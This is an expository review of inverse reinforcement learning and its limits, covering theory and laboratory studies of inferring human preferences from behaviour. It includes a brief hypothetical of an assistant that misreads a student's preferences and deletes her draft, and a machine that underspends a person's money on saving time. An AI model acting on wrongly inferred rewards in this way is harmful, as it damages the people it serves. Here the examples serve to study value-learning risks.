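A machine that acts on the inferred reward could therefore do great harm. Its regret is the gap between the most reward it could have earned for the person and what it did earn. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the machine follows, its regret is at least half the maximum possible under some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour.

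### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

Scientists usually choose among competing explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that writes out a given object. Their argument has three steps:

1. Take the shortest program for the true planner and reward. A brief extra instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns it into a program for the policy.
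2. Another brief instruction turns the policy into a degenerate pair, such as a reward of zero everywhere and a planner that always returns this policy. The degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly more complex than the true one.
3. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes one brief instruction, so the true pair and its opposite are about equally complex.

The argument depends on the programming language, because someone could design one in which the true pair is a single character. It holds for languages in which these few operations are short to write, as in ordinary languages.

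Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. It would have to record the strength of every bias and account for why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They have no proof of this, but even if the conjecture is false, simplicity would not single out the true pair, because that pair would only tie with the degenerate pairs and with its own opposite.

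Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the researcher needs "normative assumptions", or beliefs about which goals are plausible and what behaviour is reasonable. Observation can't supply these. People often agree about what others want, so they must already share some of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann call their result "no reason for despair" and hope that a few modest assumptions will suffice, given enough data.

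### Testing modest assumptions

One such assumption is that people are not too bad at getting what they want. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), the researcher sets a limit on how far each person's behaviour could fall short of the best possible, and keeps only the reward functions consistent with that limit.

The commuter's two routes take 20 and 25 minutes, and her journeys average 21. If she wants short journeys, her average is one minute worse than the best she could do, and if she wants long ones, it is four minutes worse. Assuming that she falls short by at most two minutes on average rules out the second explanation, without any formula for how she makes mistakes. Data from more people can further narrow the set of possible reward functions, because a reward function has to keep every person within their limit.

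Kim and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the rewards that remain are close to ones for which the truly best policy is optimal. This can hold even when none of the people behaves close to optimally, provided that their behaviour covers enough of the alternatives. The guarantee requires that the limits do not exclude the true reward. A limit of half a minute, for example, would exclude the commuter's dislike of travel. A reward that is the same everywhere is never excluded, so the researcher also needs a way to choose among the rewards that remain.

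Another approach is to learn the planner from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tried this with twelve simulated demonstrators on random 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or penalty. There were six types of demonstrator, each with and without softmax noise. One type planned perfectly, and the other five were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or inconsistent over time. The researchers used a neural network as the planner and adjusted the rewards until the network's policy matched the demonstrator's.

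They compared several ways of training the network. In some versions, it learned to imitate an optimal or a softmax planner, which amounts to assuming a behavioural model. In another, it learned from 7,000 grids where the rewards were known. In the last, it first learned to imitate an optimal planner, and they then trained it further while inferring the unknown rewards. The table shows how much true reward someone would earn by planning perfectly for the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum.

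| Model of the demonstrator | Average of all twelve | Optimal demonstrator | Softmax demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Network, assumes softmax | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Network, learned from known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| Network, learned from a near-optimal start | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| Network, learned from scratch | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact planner instead of a network | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |

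Learning the planner did better on average than assuming either standard model. But with an optimal demonstrator, using a network scored about ten percentage points lower than an exact calculation, and Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit. They recommend combining data with what psychologists already know about bias.

The systematic biases did surprisingly little damage in these grids. When demonstrators were biased but noise-free, the exact planner still earned between 87.5% and 98.9%, although it did not account for bias. Shah and colleagues suggest that a biased demonstrator usually still reaches the best square, and that a planner needs to know almost nothing beyond where that square is. Ignoring noise was much more harmful. Bias could matter more in a task where people often fail to reach their goals.

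The network that learned from scratch, without a modest assumption about how people decide, inferred almost worthless rewards. Its score was the same for all twelve demonstrators, which suggests that it had learned nothing about what they wanted. Yet it predicted their actions better than the network that started near optimal. When the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards, it predicted 72.4% of the optimal demonstrator's actions, against 63.6% for the other network. A successful transfer test is therefore weaker evidence for the inferred reward if the researcher has also fitted a flexible planner, because the planner may explain the success.

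### Errors that the standard models tolerate

Most studies assume that a standard behavioural model is close enough to how people decide. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out exactly how far real behaviour can depart from each model before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. The weaker criterion for reliability is that the inferred reward has the same best policies as the true one, and the stronger is that it ranks all policies in the same order.

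Their analysis separates two versions of softmax choice. In the Boltzmann-rational model, a person values each action as if all her later choices will be perfect. In the maximum-causal-entropy model, she allows for noise in her later choices when she values each action.

| Assumed model | Departures that leave the best policies correct | Departures that leave the whole ranking correct |
|---|---|---|
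| Perfect optimisation | None | None, and the ranking may be wrong even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any behaviour in which the best actions are the most likely and every action sometimes occurs | A wrong noise level |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but they have no simple description | A wrong noise level |

The Boltzmann-rational model can be quite wrong about how people choose and still meet the weaker standard. The choice probabilities need not follow an exponential curve, as long as the best action in each state is the most common one, so a person can choose carefully in some states and carelessly in others. The stronger standard doesn't allow that variation. The model can assume the wrong noise level, but the person's actual noise level must be the same in every state.

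Even the weaker guarantee fails when a systematic bias makes a worse action the most likely one. Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several sleepless nights. A researcher who attributes her behaviour to impatience, rather than to underestimating the work, might conclude that she enjoys writing through the night. An assistant built on that conclusion might delete her draft so that she could write it again.

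### Discount factors and beliefs

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities by either criterion, except in special cases, such as when only one transition carries any reward. Skalse and Abate find the discount factor result surprising because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

The driver from the previous section follows softmax choice with a discount factor of 0.9. The researcher knows that staying at A and returning from B both have a reward of zero, but he may assume the wrong discount factor. The table shows what he infers from the same behaviour under different assumed discount factors, and how often he then expects her to drive after the road to B closes.

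| Assumed discount factor | Reward for driving to B | Reward for staying at B | Predicted share driving, road closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (true) | −0.50 | 1.00 | 38% |
| 0.89 | −0.49 | 1.01 | 38% |
| 0.5 | −0.03 | 1.47 | 49% |
| 0 | 0.55 | 2.05 | 63% |

If an observer assumes that a driver ignores the future, he has to explain her trips by a liking for driving. Knowing how far ahead people plan, which some laboratory tasks can measure, would help him avoid this mistake. An assumed discount factor of 0.89 does almost no harm, but it fails the theorem's condition just as 0.5 does, because the theorem requires exactly the same best policies. Skalse and Abate presume that nearly correct values give nearly correct rewards, but they leave that analysis to later work.

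The transition probabilities that matter are the ones the person believes. Suppose the road to B has closed but the driver hasn't heard, so she still sets off on 63% of occasions. A researcher who knows about the closure and assumes she does too will infer that driving is worth 0.55 more to her than staying, when it is actually worth 0.5 less. Small errors are again much less serious. If one drive in a hundred fails and the researcher overlooks this, his estimate for driving is off by only about 0.01.

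### Temptation and false beliefs

Some departures involve how people discount future rewards. Skalse and Abate (2024) point to a large body of behavioural research in which hyperbolic discounting describes people better than the constant discount factor used in most IRL studies. Under one common formula, a reward at delay $d$ counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its size, where a larger $k$ means a more impatient person.

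With $k=1$ and delays in days, $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44 today and $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23, so a person prefers to wait for the larger sum. Thirty days later, she changes her mind, because $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth only 55. A constant discount factor can't produce this reversal, because the ratio between the two values would be the same on both dates. A researcher who assumes a constant discount factor therefore has to treat the change of mind as noise.

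*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) builds hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs into a Bayesian version of IRL. It distinguishes naive agents, who expect their future selves to keep to the plan, from sophisticated ones, who foresee that they will give in to temptation.

Suppose Alice is five steps from a vegetarian café worth 28 to her. Her route passes a donut shop three steps from her start, and another branch is two steps from her start in a different direction. Donuts are worth 10 to her, and again $k=1$. At the start, the café counts for 4.7 and the nearer donuts for 3.3, so she sets off for the café. At the door of the donut shop, the donuts count for 10 and the café, still two steps away, for 9.3. If she is naive, she goes in and eats donuts, although she values the café nearly three times as much and passed up a closer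 branch. If she is sophisticated, she has the same preferences but avoids the shop by taking a route two steps longer. By that route the café counts for 3.5 at the start, which is still more than the 3.3 for the nearer donuts.

Evans and colleagues' method assigns a probability to many combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting, noise and type of agent, given the observed path. For the path that ends in the donut shop, the most plausible explanations were a naive agent who prefers the café by a limited margin, or an agent with very noisy choices. The method also allows for ignorance. For example, a walker who took the longer route may have been heading for a noodle shop there without knowing it was closed.

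The researchers then asked people to interpret the same paths. In the first experiment, 120 participants had already seen the agent choose the café twice and knew that it had accurate information. They gave the highest ratings to explanations based on yielding to temptation or avoiding it. In the second, 31 participants explained the naive path and 40 the sophisticated one in their own words, without this background. The method and the participants agreed on the three leading kinds of explanation for each path, but temptation ranked below false beliefs and simple preferences. Temptation may have ranked lower because it explains these paths only if the rewards fall in a narrow range. In Alice's case, the café must be worth between 20 and 30 for the naive path and between 26.7 and 30 for the sophisticated one.

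In the third experiment, 50 participants saw an agent choose donuts twice and the café once. Evans and colleagues' method estimated a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café, and 54% of participants thought it did. A version of the method without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts. The reported margin of error on the 54% is seven points, which includes an even split, so the agreement is weaker than it looks. The agents in these experiments were also drawings, with no actual preferences to check the inferences against. The results show that people's inferences about temptation are similar to the method's, but not that either would be correct about a real person's preferences.

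### When irrational behaviour reveals more

A bias can also make someone's preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives an example in which a person can go for one of two rewards, worth 1 and 4, but risks falling into a hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the rewards are, so her behaviour reveals nothing about them. An optimist heads for the larger reward despite the risk, so a researcher can tell which one it is.

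This only works if the researcher knows about the optimism. Chan and colleagues found that inference was much less accurate when they treated a systematically biased person as merely noisy. When they assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength, the results were often good enough. This is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's theorems, which require certain parameters to be exactly right. Both results can be true because the theorems do not measure the size of an error.

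### How far small errors spread

Every behavioural model is imperfect, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model gives a slightly wrong reward or a completely wrong one. The commuter example shows that the error can be large. Suppose she dislikes long journeys so much that she would deliberately take the slow route on only one morning in a thousand, which corresponds to a penalty of 1.38 per minute. On another nine mornings in a thousand, she takes it absent-mindedly. She is therefore recorded taking the slow route on 1% of mornings, which gives a penalty of only 0.92 if softmax choice is assumed. However much stronger her dislike became, those nine mornings would keep the estimate below about 0.94, so the error in the reward has no upper limit even though the model is wrong about fewer than one morning in a hundred.

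The error is so large because softmax inference uses the logarithms of probabilities, which change quickly near zero. The same nine absent-minded mornings would hardly affect the estimate for someone who took each route about half the time.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, identify assumptions under which the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the behavioural model, so improving the model lowers the limit on the reward error. They checked their results in discrete and continuous control tasks with simulated and human data. The commuter's case suggests that researchers should be especially cautious about conclusions that depend on what people almost never do.

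### Omitted features and wrong choice sets

Even with the right behavioural model, the estimate can be wrong if the researcher has misunderstood what the person was choosing between. The researcher might omit a feature, such as the bakery on the commuter's fast route. If passing the bakery is worth one unit of reward to her, her true penalty is 0.077 per minute instead of the estimated 0.277. After roadworks that lengthen the route to 30 minutes, she would still take it on 65% of mornings, not the 20% the researcher predicts.

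An omitted motive does less damage if it is unrelated to the listed features. If the commuter runs errands on random days, the errands act roughly like extra noise, which shrinks all the weights but leaves their ratios about the same. The damage is greater when the missing information is related to the choice, as when hospital records leave out something the doctor could see.

A similar problem arises when the researcher is wrong about which options were available. Suppose the fast route is closed on 15% of mornings, so the commuter has to take the slow one. On the other mornings she takes the fast route 94% of the time, which gives a true penalty of 0.555 per minute. A researcher who assumes both routes were always open gets 0.277, half the true value. His model fits the overall shares perfectly, so he can't detect the mistake from them.

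If the researcher instead includes an option that the person doesn't have, the inferred preference can have the wrong sign. Suppose the researcher believes that the traveller could also take a 15-minute road, which requires a permit she doesn't have. Her average of 21 minutes is longer than the 20 minutes expected from choosing at random among the three roads, so maximum-entropy IRL infers that she enjoys travelling, at 0.061 units per minute. In this case the researcher could notice the poor fit, because the model predicts that she takes the forbidden road on 24% of mornings and she never does. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studied such errors in general and, according to Skalse and Abate, showed that some of them are catastrophic.

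### People who are still learning

The methods so far assume that a person decides in the same way throughout the record. But someone new to a city is still finding out which route is faster, and a new subscriber to a film service may try several genres before discovering that she likes thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer from such people. The learner sees the reward of each action she takes, but the observer sees only the actions.

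They first assume only that the learner is "no-regret", meaning that her average loss per step, compared with always choosing the best action, shrinks to zero over time. An observer can then find her preferred action by guessing at each step that it is whichever one she took last. In general, the observer can't learn more than this. If she takes the same action every time, she may like only that action or like all of them equally, and no method can tell which.

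More is possible if the learner makes softmax choices based on her current estimates of the rewards, and these estimates approach the truth. For repeated choices in a single state, the observer can count how often she has taken each action and apply the softmax formula backwards to these frequencies. With probability at least $1-\epsilon$, the largest error in his estimate at step $t$ is no more than

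$$\frac{2\sigma}{\kappa_t}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2m(T-1)/\epsilon)}{t-1}}+\frac{f(t-1)}{\kappa_t\,(t-1)}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of actions, $T$ is the length of the record, and $\sigma$ is the noise in her choices. The first term comes from the randomness of those choices, and the second from her mistakes about the rewards, which add up to at most $f(t-1)$ over the first $t-1$ steps. The smallest action probability, $\kappa_t$, appears in both denominators, so rare actions again make both terms larger. If her total mistakes grow only as fast as $\sqrt{t}$ and no action becomes too rare, both terms shrink towards zero.

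If a new commuter takes the fast route on 65 of her first 100 mornings and on 80% of mornings after that, the first 100 mornings give an estimated penalty of 0.124 per minute, less than half the true 0.277. After 1,000 mornings the estimate is 0.259, because the early ones have lost most of their influence. A short record of beginners' choices can therefore make people look more indifferent than they are.

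When there is more than one state, the guarantee covers the value of each action but not its immediate reward, so the ambiguities described in the previous section remain. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give only theoretical results and acknowledge that softmax choice does not capture people's limited ability to work out the values of actions.

### Learning human values by observation

Stuart Russell and others have proposed that AI systems learn what people value partly by observing them, because goals that programmers write by hand often turn out to be wrong. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell describe this as a game in which a person and a machine both try to maximise the person's reward, which only the person knows at the start.

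Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is a direct objection to any method that relies on observation alone. A machine that observes someone smoking every day can't learn from more data whether she values smoking or keeps failing to quit, unless it already assumes something about which lapses count as mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be. Asking people to judge their own rationality doesn't remove the difficulty, because their answers can depend on details as small as the order of the questions.

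Defenders can reply that inference need not be free of assumptions, because people use background knowledge to learn what others want every day, and a machine could use the same knowledge. Russell co-wrote the paper on learning agents, which replaces the assumption that people already act almost optimally with a weaker one and works out what can still be inferred. Evans and colleagues suggest that a machine should assign probabilities to several explanations of a person's behaviour, so that it stays unsure about her preferences when the evidence is ambiguous.

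This reply is a good answer to the claim that inference is impossible. A machine that assumes people are roughly competent can reject the reversed reward, and Hong and colleagues' result gives some reason to expect better models of people to produce better estimates. The reply is less convincing as a guarantee of safety, because considering several explanations helps only if the true one is among them. For the commuter whose fast route is closed on 15% of mornings, a machine that leaves out closures would, after a thousand mornings, put 95% probability on her penalty being between 0.25 and 0.31 per minute, when it is really 0.555. It would still recommend the right road, but if it had to decide how much of her money to spend on saving time, it would spend about half of what the time is worth to her.

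## Laboratory games and tasks with human participants

In a laboratory game, the researcher writes the rules and so knows the transition probabilities and available actions exactly. Errors about either can badly distort an inferred reward. The researcher also sets the score, and can assign people to conditions at random, put everyone in the same situation many times, and give them questionnaires. But participants may misunderstand the rules or care about something other than the score, and the researcher still has to assume a behavioural model.

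### A puzzle with a known goal

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves disks of different sizes between three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In *Fostering human learning in sequential decision-making*, Gupta, Biswas and Srivastava (2024) gave the puzzle to people recruited online who said they had never played it. Each puzzle showed a target arrangement, and players could use at most one and a half times the minimum number of moves. Because everyone knew the target, the study offers a rough check on whether IRL correctly assigns the reward to that arrangement.

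With four disks there are 81 arrangements, which fall into three regions of 27 according to where the largest disk is. The largest disk can move only when the other three are stacked together on another peg, so a player has to pass through one of a few gateway arrangements to get from one region to another. Every puzzle started in one region and had its target in another.

Groups of 20 players received different kinds of help. Players without feedback solved 58% of their four-disk puzzles. Those who saw "good move" or "bad move" after every step solved 91.5%, and those who were also shown the right gateway solved 94%. All groups then tried a five-disk puzzle without help, and the success rates for these three groups were 28%, 41% and 54%, respectively.

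Gupta and colleagues recruited another 20 people for each of these three conditions and applied maximum-entropy IRL to the second half of the four-disk attempts, with a separate reward weight for each arrangement. For players without feedback, the method estimated high rewards in the region that contained the target and in the region on the opposite side. The researchers attribute the rewards on the wrong side mainly to failed attempts, and these rewards were smaller in the groups that solved more puzzles. Players who knew the target are very unlikely to have wanted to be on the wrong side. They were lost, and their systematic mistakes showed up as preferences because the model allows only for random noise.

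When Gupta and colleagues used only the successful attempts, most of the misplaced reward disappeared, and so did much of the difference between the groups. Excluding failures makes the inferred reward look more sensible, but it also removes the evidence that some groups found the puzzle harder. The maps of inferred reward are therefore a better guide to where players went wrong than to what they wanted.

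Gupta and colleagues also tested how people use feedback. A model that ignored feedback, with rewards in eight arrangements, fitted poorly. It scored between 30.5 and 44.0 on a measure of misfit that penalises extra parameters. Adding the feedback to the long-term value of each move lowered the scores to between 21.3 and 27.7. The researchers conclude that people treat feedback as information about long-term success. However, a model that used only the feedback, with no inferred reward, did almost as well, at 22.2 to 28.4. "Good move" meant that the move brought the player closer to the target, and players saw the message only after moving. Someone who had worked out the solution and ignored the messages would therefore fit the feedback models just as well.

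### Sharing onions

Unlike the puzzle, which has one player and one goal, two-player games let researchers study motives that the score does not reward, such as a willingness to help. *Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) tried to infer how much two groups of people valued helping a stranger, and to find out whether an artificial agent could learn this by watching them.

Researchers recruited 300 adults in the United States, of whom 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino. They expected Latino participants to share more, because earlier research had described Latino culture as more collectivist. Participants played a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which a chef earns 10 points by putting three onions in a pot, waiting for the soup and delivering it. Two chefs worked in adjoining kitchens for 60 seconds, each with a separate score. The left-hand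 chef had onions close to the stove, while the right-hand chef had a long walk to fetch them. The left-hand chef could help by putting an onion on a counter between the kitchens, but would then have less time to make soup.

Each participant played three rounds without knowing that their partner was a computer program. In the first and third rounds, the participant had the easy kitchen, and the program called for help whenever it walked past the shared counter empty-handed. In the second round, they swapped sides, and the program shared onions with a randomly chosen half of the participants and never with the other half.

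In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, and White participants 0.14. A difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance, but the groups overlapped a great deal. The standard deviations were 0.28 and 0.21, so the averages were only about 0.4 standard deviations apart. Women made up 78% of the White participants and 52% of the Latino participants, and Oliveira and colleagues report that gender and political leaning also influenced behaviour. The comparison therefore does not isolate culture as the reason the two samples behaved differently.

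The random assignment in the second round gives stronger evidence about what causes sharing. Participants whose partner had helped them shared significantly more in the third round than in the first, while those whose partner had not helped them shared about as much as before. A minute of help from a partner was therefore enough to increase sharing. By the third round, the difference between Latino and White participants was no longer statistically significant.

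### The reward fitted to each group

Oliveira and colleagues applied IRL only to the first round. They cut the recordings into 2,958 short traces, each beginning when a participant picked up an onion and ending when it reached the participant's own pot or the shared counter. About 16% ended at the counter. They used the neural-network version of maximum-entropy IRL, which computed a reward from 18 numbers describing the state of the game, including the chef's position, whether there was an onion on the counter and whether the other chef was holding one.

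The researchers fitted one reward function to all the Latino participants and another to all the White participants. For comparison, they also fitted one to the traces that ended in sharing and one to those that ended in cooking. To summarise each function, they divided its average reward per step along a typical sharing path by its average along a typical cooking path. This "sharing ratio" was highest for the function fitted to sharing traces, followed by those fitted to Latino participants, White participants and cooking traces.

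That order matches how often each group shared, as it should if the fitting worked. This is only a test of fit.

The individual features are more informative. Onions in the participant's own pot had a high value in both groups' reward functions. An onion on the shared counter and the other chef holding an onion both had a higher value in the Latino group's reward function than in the White group's. On a scale where an onion in the participant's own pot was worth 1, the other chef holding an onion was worth 0.27 in the Latino group's reward function and 0.08 in the White group's.

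There are at least two obstacles to reading these numbers as how much each group cares about a stranger. First, each trace stops when the onion reaches the counter, before the other chef can pick it up, so the traces don't show what participants would do to put an onion in the other chef's hands. Yet 0.27 and 0.08 are supposed to represent how much participants value that outcome. Second, participants' beliefs can be mistaken for their motives. Someone who didn't notice the call for help, or guessed that the partner was a program, would get a low value for helping however generous they were. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure what participants believed about the partner.

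A single reward function for a whole group also may not describe anyone in it. If half the members never shared and half shared at every opportunity, the fitted reward would describe a group of moderate sharers. The standard deviations in this study were larger than the averages, so individuals differed widely in ways that the two reward functions cannot represent. The functions also cannot represent the effect of receiving help, because none of the 18 numbers records how the partner behaved earlier.

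### New kitchens and a donation task

Oliveira and colleagues tested the fitted rewards in six new kitchen layouts without further training. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three layouts, more steps in two and about the same number in one. The Latino reward function had the higher sharing ratio in all six.

They then turned to a different problem, in which an agent repeatedly decides whether to keep its money or donate one unit to a poorer agent. Each agent has expenses of one or two units per step. The donor's salary averages 1.25 units per step and its expenses average 1.2, so it has little to spare, while the other agent's income is far below its expenses. The researchers replaced "onions in pot" by hand with "I have the resource", and "other agent has onion" with "other agent has the resource". They kept the values of 1 for the first and 0.27 or 0.08 for the second, added a penalty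 of 1 for running out of money, and trained the agents with reinforcement learning. The agent with the Latino values donated more often than the one with the White values, and still did so when the researchers varied the expenses and the length of the task.

The result follows almost directly from the numbers. Suppose that a donated unit keeps the poorer agent solvent for one more step, which is worth 0.27 to the donor with the Latino values and 0.08 with the White ones. If the donor later runs out for one step because of the donation, it loses 2, the missing reward of 1 plus the penalty of 1. It should therefore donate if the chance of this is below 13.5% with the Latino values or 4% with the White ones. Unsurprisingly, the simulation shows that agents donate more when they place a larger value on the other agent's money.

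No people took part in the donation task or played in the new kitchens, so we don't know whether Latino and White people would differ in the same way as the agents did. Oliveira and colleagues say that testing this would be informative, and that a mismatch would mean the agent had learned the wrong values. They also give a reason to expect a mismatch. An earlier study found that Maasai men in East Africa played a standard trust game differently when the researcher described it in terms of a local tradition of gifts.

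The choice of features matters here too, because the Latino reward function also gave more value to an onion on the counter, and the researchers left this feature out of the donation task. If participants cared about answering a call for help, rather than about what the other chef ended up with, their motive might not apply to money. The original result might also change if pay depended on points. Participants received a flat fee of about $2 (on the main recruitment site), so sharing an onion lowered their score but not their pay.

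Oliveira and colleagues note that an imitation learner could have reproduced each group's average sharing in the original kitchen. They claim that IRL has an advantage in the new situations, but they had no human behaviour to compare with there.

### Crossing roads and overtaking cars

Two further studies fitted a separate reward function to each participant, which allows comparisons between individuals. The earlier one (Lee, Song, Oh and Ahn, 2024) used adversarial IRL to analyse how 47 people played a driving game. Players drove along a three-lane road among 35 other cars and scored points at a rate that grew with the square of their speed. An attempt ended when the player crashed, ran out of fuel or overtook every car. Players took considerable risks, and 72% of attempts ended in a crash.

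*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed these recordings together with a newer set from 52 people playing a pedestrian game. Players had 30 seconds to cross a series of roads, with a bonus for finishing early and a penalty for being hit that depended on the car's colour. Each player made between 85 and 146 attempts, which provided far more data per person than a minute of cooking.

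Standard adversarial IRL assumes that people take all future rewards into account. Kim and colleagues instead assume that people look a limited number of steps ahead, and that this number changes with the situation. Their method has two stages:

1. It learns one reward function for each participant, along with four policies that all use it. Each policy adds up rewards over a different number of steps and relies on a learned estimate for everything after that. The depths are 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps for pedestrians, and 12 to 24 steps for drivers, or 2.4 to 4.8 seconds.
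2. It then keeps the reward function and the policies fixed and trains a small network, called a router, to decide how much weight each policy gets in each situation. The router learns by predicting the participant's recorded actions.

The researchers tested the predictions on maps and traffic scenarios left out of training. The table shows how often each model's most probable action matched the participant's, averaged over training runs.

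| Model | Pedestrians | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| New reward, one fixed planning depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| New reward, mix of depths fixed for each attempt | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| New reward, mix of depths changes with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct copying, no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |
| Always predicting the most common action | 41.4% | 79.4% |

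The last row comes from the action rates that Kim and colleagues report for the same test attempts. Drivers did nothing in 79.4% of the recorded steps, so always predicting no action is more accurate than every model with a reward function. The improvement from 62.9% to 71.8% is real, but the lower-scoring model often predicted an action when the driver took none.

A second measure is based on the probability a model gives to what people actually did, and lower scores are better. For pedestrians, the new method scored 1.58 and standard adversarial IRL scored 15.7, which means the standard model often gave the participant's action a probability near zero. However, the new method's score is only slightly better than the $\ln 5$, or about 1.61, that would come from giving each of the five actions an equal chance. Direct copying scored 0.95.

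The IRL models do better when they play the game themselves. The researchers compared each pedestrian's success rate with that of the model. The average gap was 17.8 percentage points for the new method, 19.0 for direct copying and 28.0 for standard adversarial IRL. With only eight test attempts per person, chance alone would produce a gap of about 12 points even for a perfect model, so the small advantage over copying is weak evidence that the new method is better.

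### A better reward or a better planner?

The second, third and fourth rows of the table use the same reward function and set of policies, so any difference between them must come from how the model combines planning depths. This accounts for 6.4 of the 8.9 percentage points gained over standard adversarial IRL for drivers, and 3.7 of the 9.8 points for pedestrians. The remaining gain is between the first and second rows, which differ in both reward function and planning depth. Training the depth-limited policies on the standard reward function would show how much each contributed.

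The two methods inferred similar rewards. For each participant, Kim and colleagues compared the rewards that the two methods gave to every action in the recorded situations. The average correlation was 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. Repeating the training from a different random start also changed the rewards somewhat. For pedestrians, the correlation between runs was about 0.80 with the new method and 0.85 with the other; for drivers, it was about 0.87 and 0.83. Psychologists routinely correct for this kind of unreliability by dividing the correlation between two measures by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. The correction raises the correlation between the two methods to about 0.91 for pedestrians and 1.0 for drivers, so most of the gain probably came from the planner.

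The two assumptions about planning led to similar rewards, which is somewhat reassuring because changing the assumed planning depth could in principle have changed the inferred reward a great deal. But the two methods are mostly the same, so their agreement doesn't show that either is right. Kim and colleagues are careful to describe the reward as a summary of a participant's behaviour within one environment, not as an identified true reward.

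There is some evidence that the inferred reward is more than a restatement of the policy, unlike a reward of $\log \pi$. The researchers sorted the situations participants faced as pedestrians into ten types, by whether they were on a road and how close the nearest car was. The inferred reward was higher for moving forward than for waiting in all ten, but in six of them participants waited more often than they moved forward. A person who wants to reach the other side but waits for a gap in the traffic would produce this pattern.

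However, at the end of each attempt during training, Kim and colleagues added rewards and penalties that were not part of the inferred reward function, including a penalty for collisions in both games. The inferred reward therefore did not have to explain by itself why people avoid being run over. The added penalty was the same for every participant, regardless of how much they feared collisions.

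### Agreement with questionnaires

Questionnaires give researchers an independent measure to compare with a model's inferences. Matches are hard to find because scores on personality questionnaires and laboratory tasks often correlate weakly, even when both are meant to measure the same trait.

In a 2024 driving study, Kim and colleagues report that performance in a driving game correlated more strongly with self-reported impulsivity than traditional laboratory measures did. Participants also completed a task in which they chose between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones, and another in which they had to withhold a response. The finding supports the use of realistic games, but measuring how well someone played does not require inferring a reward function.

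Kim and colleagues tested two links involving planning depth. They expected anxious people to vary their planning depth less from one situation to another. Among the 52 pedestrians, the correlation between anxiety and this variability was −0.295 (95% confidence interval −0.53 to −0.02). This accounts for about 9% of the variation in people's rankings. Adjusting for each person's game score weakened the correlation to −0.225, and the confidence interval then included zero.

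The researchers also expected impulsive people to change their planning depth by a different amount when a car was near. Their questionnaire measured motor impulsivity, a tendency to act without thinking. Among drivers, its correlation with the change in depth was 0.290, or 0.423 after allowing for the score. Among pedestrians, it was −0.175, or −0.245 after allowing for the score, and neither was statistically significant. The signs may differ because pedestrians as a group shifted towards shorter planning near a car and drivers towards longer planning, so the more impulsive players in both games shifted further in the same direction as their group. This explanation is less convincing because the researchers did not predict it in advance, and the pedestrian result is too weak to confirm it.

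The measurements behind these correlations are also fragile. When Kim and colleagues repeated the training for drivers, the change in depth near a car correlated only about 0.2 on average between runs. They averaged three runs to reduce this inconsistency. For pedestrians, the link with anxiety depended on how long they trained the router, and longer training made it stronger. They chose 500 training steps, partly because this made the depth measures more consistent between runs. In a separate check on one training run, they used the usual rule for avoiding overfitting and stopped training the router when its predictions on set-aside data no longer improved. The correlation with anxiety then disappeared (−0.002).

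Even a strong correlation here would support only the inferred planning depth, not the inferred reward. None of the study's questionnaires tests whether the model correctly estimates how much a participant wanted to cross quickly or feared being hit. A more direct test would be to ask participants how much they minded each kind of collision and compare their answers with an inferred penalty.

### Whether people infer rewards in this way

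In 2009 the cognitive scientists Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed that people work out what others want by inverse planning, in which they assume that others plan sensibly and reason backwards from their actions to their goals. Evans and colleagues' experiments with Alice and the donut shop follow the same line of research. If the proposal is right, IRL is also a theory of how people understand each other. Experiments can test it against simpler theories.

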